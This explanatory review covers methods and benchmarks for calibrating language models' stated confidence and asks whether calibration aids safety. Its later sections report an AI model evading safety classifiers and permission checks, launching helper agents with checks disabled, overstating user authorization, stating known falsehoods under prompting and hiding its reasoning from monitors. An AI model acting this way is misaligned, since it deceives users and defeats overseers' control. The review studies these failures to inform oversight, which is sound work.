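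A reward that can't be gamed doesn't guarantee successful training. Training with one such reward, which has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score, reduced accuracy on the easiest third of a set of hard mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, although it did little harm on the other datasets.

Among rewards that pass the test, some penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In the experiments, models mostly ended up with whichever bias their reward penalized less.

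### Rewarding abstention

Another approach rewards the model for saying "I don't know". Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then required the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, far worse than RLCR's 0.03. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage, since the model hadn't been trained to state a number. But the reward only teaches the model whether its confidence is above or below 50%, not how to distinguish 55% from 95%. Damani and colleagues also warn that a model which learns to decline hard questions stops attempting them, and so can't learn to solve them.

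Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model to handle every confidence threshold. They put a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is Chow's scoring. This failed in preliminary tests with Qwen3 4B. The model refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold.

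It worked better to have the model state a confidence and apply the thresholds afterwards. The researchers rescaled the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, so that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns $2t-1$ and a wrong answer earns −1. If the answer counts only when $t$ is at most the stated confidence $q$, the average over all thresholds is

$$\int_0^q (2z-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qz - q^2 = z - (q-z)^2.$$

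This is the reward used in RLCR. Damani and colleagues arrived at it by fixing a flaw in the Brier score, while Wu and colleagues arrived at it by averaging over users with different tolerances for error.

Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence signal that reinforcement learning can produce as a by-product. The PPO algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will receive. If the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. They trained only on mathematics and tested on SimpleQA and BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't use fixed bins.

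| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Confidence reward | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Critic | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The trained 4B model separated its right answers from its wrong ones on BeyondAIME better than GPT-5 did, though GPT-5 had no special training for the task. Correctness-only training raised the 4B model's accuracy to 36%, so the confidence reward did not reduce accuracy here.

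Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new domains, and point out that the model's calibration error on SimpleQA matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The AUROC supports a modest version of this claim, but the calibration error doesn't. The model was right 6% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.46, so its average stated confidence must have been about 50%. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would make the right choice on 54% of the questions, compared with 94% if it declined every question.

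### Training without an answer key

All of these rewards depend on knowing which answers are right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* instead tries to correct the reward models used in RLHF, which give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Its first method, PPO-M, attaches random confidence scores to pairs of human-ranked answers. It then fine-tunes the reward model to score the chosen answer higher when its stated confidence is high, and the rejected answer higher when its stated confidence is low.

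The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from the reply, scores what remains as $\hat r$ and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

If the average is 1 and an answer scores 3, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 4.6 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.4. If the answer scores 0, stating 90% confidence gives a reward of −0.8 and stating 10% gives 0.8.

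PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered ECE compared with standard RLHF on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, without a general loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, PPO-M reduced the Llama model's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. However, PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so it rewards exaggeration, as absolute error does. The best policy is to state 100% for any answer expected to score above average and 0% for any other. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both methods on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, close to the 0.346 of their own untrained model. This isn't surprising, because human preferences are a weak guide to whether a trivia answer is true.

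van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, do without human labels as well. Their method generates ten solutions to each problem and ranks them by how far the model's favourite token leads the runner-up within the final answer. It then treats the more confident solutions as preferred and runs ordinary preference training.

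The effect on calibration was mixed. With PPO, Gemma 2 2B's ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051 on an easy science set, but on GSM8K ECE hardly changed for either model tested (0.122 to 0.125, and 0.429 to 0.419). Accuracy on GSM8K rose by three to five points. With DPO, Gemma's ECE got worse on all three sets. The method rewards confidence itself, so it should improve calibration only where confident solutions are right often enough for accuracy to rise to match the model's confidence.

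### The habit of high confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues, who found that small reasoning models rarely state low confidence, show why this slows training. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on some type of question, but states 90% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 50% in the other one. Under the Brier score, 90% earns −0.41 on average and 50% earns −0.25, so the better report should win. The push towards a report equals its probability times its advantage over the average reward, which here is

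$$0.01 \times (-0.25 + 0.4084) \approx 0.0016.$$

If the model used the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.04, about 25 times as strong. In their run of RLCR on Qwen3 8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise. The model had moved between a few numbers it used often until the average was about right, without learning which answers should get the lower ones. Another possible cause is that the standard form of GRPO, which they describe, divides by the spread of rewards. Bereket and Leskovec had traced overconfidence to that step, and Damani and colleagues removed it.

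Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result, counted as 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 30 attempts succeed, the correct ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 matches the success rate of 60%. The researchers choose equal numbers of examples at each confidence level and train the model to copy the reasoning only from correct attempts. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, after training on mathematics.

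| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.81 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.70 |
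| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.87 | 45.6% | 0.189 | 0.74 |

The supervised stage improved both methods and three others that the researchers tested. Alone, it lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from the original model's 0.66 to 0.61, so reinforcement learning was still necessary. In the comparison, training answers and confidence together, as RLCR does, was not clearly better or worse than training confidence afterwards.

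### New tasks and imperfect grading

In these experiments, calibration error on unfamiliar tasks usually remained between about 0.1 and 0.3 even after the best training. Averages can also hide large differences. Damani and colleagues note that their correctness-only model, which states 85% to 100% confidence in every answer, looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it got about 90% of those questions right. On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than with the correctness-only model.

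Even on familiar tasks, a model learns to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If a grader rejects 5% of right answers because of their wording, a model certain of its answer should learn to report 95% confidence. This is a practical concern because the HotpotQA training used exact text matching to grade answers. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, partly because grading errors had made training unstable.

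Longer replies can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Wu and colleagues had their model give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution and trained it using only the final answer. When they took the lowest confidence among the steps as the confidence in the whole solution, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79. The critic was less useful here because its estimate fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. Even this experiment relied on problems with known final answers, which essays and advice don't have.

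It is also unclear what a model should learn when a question lacks necessary information. Tan and colleagues point out that the model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with confidence near zero. A grader that counts every abstention as wrong trains the model to guess with low confidence.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model could earn most of these rewards by learning which questions are hard, without learning anything about its own knowledge. Some evidence suggests that models learn more than that. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question and recorded the model's stated confidence in each. They compared these with the confidences from 16 separate analyses of a single solution. Confidence varied noticeably more across different solutions than across analyses of the same one, so it depended partly on the solution, not just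 the question.

But a model doesn't need self-knowledge to judge a written solution either. In another test, separate classifiers learned to predict whether answers were right. Some read RLCR's solutions and analyses, with the stated confidence removed, and others read ordinary solutions with no analysis. Small classifiers did better with the analyses, but 7B classifiers did about equally well with both. A capable separate classifier could apparently find most signs of error in the solution itself.

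After Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Mathematics can't have taught it which trivia questions are hard, so the training probably taught it to use information it already had. That information could be about its own knowledge, or it could be a general pattern, learned in pretraining, that questions about obscure people are difficult. Kadavath and colleagues' earlier test could help to distinguish these explanations. If training improved a model's predictions of its own successes more than its predictions of another model's, it would have learned something about itself.

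## Do frontier developers use this work, and does it make models safer?

Experiments on small models show that training can make stated confidence much more accurate. Developers of the most capable models publish little about whether they do anything similar. They mostly report wrong answers and abstentions, so outside researchers produce most of the calibration figures for current models. Whether better calibration would make those models safer is also disputed, and part of the disagreement is about which metric to use.

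### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards that developers published with nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Each release's documents gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration figure. OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in 2023, but later releases did not include one. The researchers offer the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

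Reporting calibration would take developers little extra work. Most of the benchmarks in these reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so developers would only need to record the model's confidence as well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame convention for the lack of reporting. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column, and reviewers to treat a missing calibration figure as they would missing training settings.

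Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, follows the same pattern. Its table of contents lists no calibration test. Its section on factual errors uses the public questions from AA-Omniscience and sorts the answers into right, wrong and abstained. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, though the difference was within the error bars. It abstained less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

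Such counts are useful, but they don't measure calibration. A net score of 0.57 could come from a model that gets 70% of questions right and 13% wrong, or from one that gets 57% right and declines the rest. Even with the full breakdown, a user can't tell which answers to doubt. If the first model attached 50% confidence to its wrong answers and 95% to its right ones, a careful user could catch most of the errors. If it attached 95% to every answer, the counts would be the same, but the user could catch none of the errors.

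Rankings also depend on the measure used. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on an earlier release, Claude Fable 5 came first on the overall AA-Omniscience index but 15th on the measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

Developers ask their models for calibrated language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration among the properties that make up honesty and defines it as "expressing appropriate uncertainty; not guessing when confidence is low". The card treats these properties as part of the model's adherence to its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The separate honesty tests that Anthropic lists in the card cover invented facts, questions with false premises, invented inputs and honesty under pressure, but none of them compares the model's confidence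 with its accuracy.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec, which has ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Like Chow's scoring, this ranking places abstention between right and wrong answers, but it also separates hedged answers from confident ones. It doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so a model that follows it could reasonably decline to answer below 20% confidence or below 80%.

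The word "calibration" appears in system cards, but often in another sense. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic uses it for how well the model times and measures its response to potentially harmful requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a later card that calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing research were. This is closer to the usual meaning, but it is a judgment from an exercise with expert teams and has no error figure.

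A developer that doesn't publish calibration figures may still measure calibration internally. OpenAI and Anthropic may well do so, since their researchers wrote several of the main papers on the subject. But without published results, outsiders can't compare models or see whether a new one is worse calibrated than the last.

### A very hard exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, is one of the few prominent benchmarks that report calibration error. Models give a confidence level with each answer, and the leaderboard lists calibration error beside accuracy. Developers mainly quote the accuracy, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 places the exam among its capability tests.

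The calibration figure is hard to interpret by itself because the exam's questions were chosen to be difficult for models. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, its calibration error falls from 0.85 to 0.45, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. A falling error on this exam is therefore good evidence of better calibration only if the average stated confidence has also fallen, or has begun to differ between right and wrong answers.

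### Forecasting

Forecasting questions also avoid the problem that a model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, built from yes-or-no questions on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. Nel drew 300 questions that had resolved after October 1, 2025, later than the stated knowledge cutoff of any model tested. Each model received the question and the rules for settling it, answered "yes" or "no", and then rated its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

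Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120, and was the only model with a better Brier score than a constant forecast of the base rate. "Yes" was right 40% of the time, so always forecasting 40% scores 0.24, while Claude scored 0.227. GPT-5.2, run with extended reasoning, had the highest ECE, at 0.395. Nel concluded that more reasoning makes calibration worse.

Nel's own tables suggest that much of the difference comes from a mix-up over what the models' numbers meant. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" in 69 of 300 cases but wrote a number of 50 or more in 299. It therefore answered "no" with a high number at least 230 times, presumably meaning that it was confident in "no". The scoring treated each of those numbers as a high probability of "yes". The table compares these counts for all five models. Its last column subtracts accuracy from Nel's average confidence, which treats 10% for "yes" as 90%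 for "no" and so is much less sensitive to the mix-up.

| Model | Accuracy | Published ECE | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 50 or more | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | 4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | 16.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | 14.8 points |
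| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | 9.4 points |

Only Claude's two counts roughly agree. A corrected ECE would be at least as large as the gap in the last column. All five models still look overconfident, and Claude still looks best, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, since Qwen3's gap is larger. This fits another of Nel's results, that GPT-5.2 was wrong 28% of the time when it was more than 90% confident. That error rate is serious, but far below the 66% that the published reliability table implies. KalshiBench is therefore fair evidence that these models are overconfident, but poor evidence that reasoning causes it.

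By summer 2026 the best automated forecasters had caught up with skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs built around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap of that size would be unremarkable if the two teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20.03 points. People still held the top four places in the individual rankings, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

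These scores don't measure calibration alone, because a forecaster can also score better by knowing more. But Metaculus uses a form of the log score, which heavily penalizes confident errors, so a badly overconfident team would have struggled to come so close.

The contest also differs from KalshiBench in letting bots add other steps around the model, whereas KalshiBench tests a model's answer to a single prompt. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard for major models on a fixed prompt, separate from the tournaments in which developers enter their own bots. The tie is therefore stronger evidence about what a system built for forecasting can do than about the confidence an ordinary user sees in a chatbot.

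The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its conclusion on a benchmark that compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and it concedes that it has few comparisons from its own client work. It also cites the large leads that Metaculus' professional forecasters used to hold over models, but those leads had almost disappeared by 2026.

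There is less evidence on ordinary chatbot replies. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded repeated replies to 22 of the questions by hand. One criterion was whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits. Many replies were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and several chatbots gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A sentence saying that the rules differ would fix the second fault without a confidence score.

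### Does calibration simply follow capability?

Some critics suspect that much safety research just measures how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a wide range of safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

For most of the benchmarks, they first collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. Finally, they correlated the capability score with scores on each safety benchmark. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to distinguish from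 another capability test. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. TruthfulQA, which researchers often use to measure truthfulness, had a correlation of 81.2%. Resistance to sycophancy fell as capability rose (−66.8%).

For calibration, Ren and colleagues used plain accuracy in place of the capability score, and the result depended entirely on the metric. They compared the Brier score with root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, a relative of ECE that squares each gap before averaging. If $a(c)$ is the accuracy of answers given at confidence $c$, it equals

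$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c) - c)^2\bigr]}.$$

| Metric | Correlation with accuracy, chat models on MMLU | Correlation with accuracy, image classifiers on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

By the Brier score, then, calibration is almost the same thing as accuracy, and a developer could claim progress on it just by training a larger model. By RMS calibration error it is a separate property. The reason is that the Brier score contains the square of RMS calibration error plus another term:

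$$\text{BS} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c)-c)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\bigr].$$

Ren and colleagues call the second part the refinement term. It shrinks as accuracy at each confidence level approaches 100%, whatever confidence the model states. In the earlier example of 200 answers, the Brier score of 0.245 consists of 0.020 for miscalibration and 0.225 for refinement. If one model is 60% confident in every answer and another is 90% confident, and each is right that often, both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09.

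Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy stays fixed, but they object to using it to rank different models. Researchers could agree to use it only for comparisons on a single model, but Ren and colleagues argue that such norms have historically been weak because later work easily ignores them. They recommend RMS calibration error instead.

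The drawback of that recommendation is that RMS calibration error, like ECE, drops to zero if a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. A developer who trained towards it could end up with a model whose confidence doesn't distinguish likely errors from likely successes. The Brier score rewards that distinction through its refinement term, but the same term makes the score track accuracy. Replacing the Brier score with calibration error therefore removes an opportunity for safetywashing but lets uninformative confidence score well. Publishing calibration error alongside a measure of discrimination such as AUROC addresses both problems, although comparing AUROC between models also requires some care.

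The low correlation that Ren and colleagues found in one set of models may not hold in others. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons of language models, more accurate models tended to have a lower ECE. Both results can hold, because the relationship depends on how much confidence varies between models. If all the models state similar, high confidence, their calibration error will depend mainly on their accuracy, but if confidence also varies a lot, accuracy alone will predict the error poorly. Since a lower calibration error can reflect higher accuracy too, a developer who reports an improvement should also report how accuracy changed.

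A property isn't important just because it is independent of capability. A benchmark that graded models at random would also have a near-zero correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues make the same point about low correlations in general, and they note that critics of calibration research mostly call it too easy or not important enough. Their test is about where researchers should spend their effort, since a problem that shrinks as models improve may not need specialists. Calibration error passes because it didn't reliably shrink as accuracy rose, and it was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Whether calibration deserves the effort depends on what accurate confidence would prevent.

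### What honest doubt offers an overseer

Safety researchers took an interest in the question well before chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, named five practical problems, including how to make a system recognize when its surroundings differ from its training data, where it may be confidently wrong. Kadavath and colleagues later treated a model's knowledge of its own limits as a step towards honest AI.

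The practical argument for this work is that it helps people who can't check everything a model produces. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 50 of them contain serious errors, and a reviewer has time to read 100. A reviewer who picks at random will catch five of the faulty reports on average. If the model assigns lower confidence to the faulty reports, a reviewer who reads the least confident ones first might catch most of them. This benefit depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates faulty reports from sound ones, so it remains even if all the confidences are too high. Calibration matters when someone has to decide how many reports to read, or whether to use the model for the job at all.

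Developers also use models to supervise other models, which can spread miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that an overconfident judge biases the rankings it produces, and that a model writing training data passes its confident errors to the next model. Anthropic found a related fault in Mythos 5.1, which graded transcripts of bad behaviour slightly more leniently when told that another Claude had produced them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but averaging over more transcripts won't remove such biases because they run in one direction.

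All of this assumes that the model reports its doubts honestly. The MASK test elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It would write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt steered it to do so. In its reasoning, it recognized the claim as false but judged the request "low-harm".

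A calibration test would miss this, because its questions are neutral and give the model no reason to misstate its confidence. A perfect score on trivia shows that the model can report its uncertainty, but not that it will do so when an instruction or a goal favours something else. A model can even fail deliberately and still be calibrated. In Damani and colleagues' guessing game, the model that always gave a wrong answer with zero confidence was perfectly calibrated.

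Reading a model's reasoning offers a partial check that may be getting weaker. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's monitorability, roughly how well its reasoning reveals what it is doing, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning.

A simpler objection is that calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not how its knowledge is used. A model that could accurately identify which approach had a 90% chance of working would be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models had far more knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and accurate confidence would not make that knowledge less dangerous.

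### Rare failures

A model can score very well on an average such as expected calibration error (ECE) and still make the errors that matter most. If one answer in 10,000 changes from right to catastrophically wrong, ECE changes by at most 0.0001. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

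Testing for rare failures takes many trials. A developer who wants 95% assurance that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, by the same reasoning that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for their guaranteed error rates. Calibration benchmarks usually have a few thousand questions, and hardly any of them are about dangerous actions.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that frontier models can take actions at very low probabilities, which standard calibration metrics will not detect. Anthropic's card addresses this concern with a test of whether the model can intentionally do something very rarely.

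A high average score can hide failures even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. Part of that drop is expected, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt has only an 89% chance of succeeding on four independent attempts in a row. But the consistency score is closer to what users experience with a system that acts many times a day.

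Recalibration and confidence training both work best on questions like those used to fit them, and safety-critical cases are often ones that nobody thought to include. This is a reason to doubt a published calibration figure outside the test conditions, though calibration can still be useful within them.

### Agents that should stop and ask

The case that this work makes models safer is strongest for agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe confidence as the signal that determines whether an agent acts, asks the user or stops. When one component is overconfident, its mistakes pass to the next.

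Small errors in confidence can become large ones over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An agent that believes it has a 99% chance of getting each step right will expect an 82% chance of finishing the task. If its true chance is 95% per step, its chance of finishing is only 36%. A calibration error of four points per step, which would look good on most benchmarks, becomes an error of 46 points over the whole task. The gap would be smaller for an agent that checks its work as it goes.

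Calibration at high confidence is especially important for irreversible actions. If deleting the right files gains 1 point and deleting the wrong ones loses 99, Chow's rule requires more than 99% confidence to proceed. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence but is right 95% of the time would delete the files and lose 4 points per deletion on average. Few calibration studies have enough data on the relevant kind of action to distinguish 99.5% accuracy from 95%, let alone from 99.9%.

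In a 2025 position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the traditional split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty suits LLM agents poorly because it assumes a fixed question. In a conversation, the agent can ask for missing information, so uncertainty that seemed irreducible can become reducible. They propose more research on uncertainty that arises when the user hasn't fully specified the task, follow-up questions that reduce it, and ways of expressing doubt that go beyond a single number.

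Some of Anthropic's reported incidents fit that description. Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around a restriction by overstating what the user had authorized, and it was more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. Anthropic judged that in the incidents the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. An agent in this position may be right that a command will work, but it needs to estimate the probability that the user has permitted the command, and a benchmark of factual questions doesn't test that. A suitable test would have to record what the user wanted, vary how clearly the instructions conveyed it, and count both unauthorized actions and unnecessary questions.
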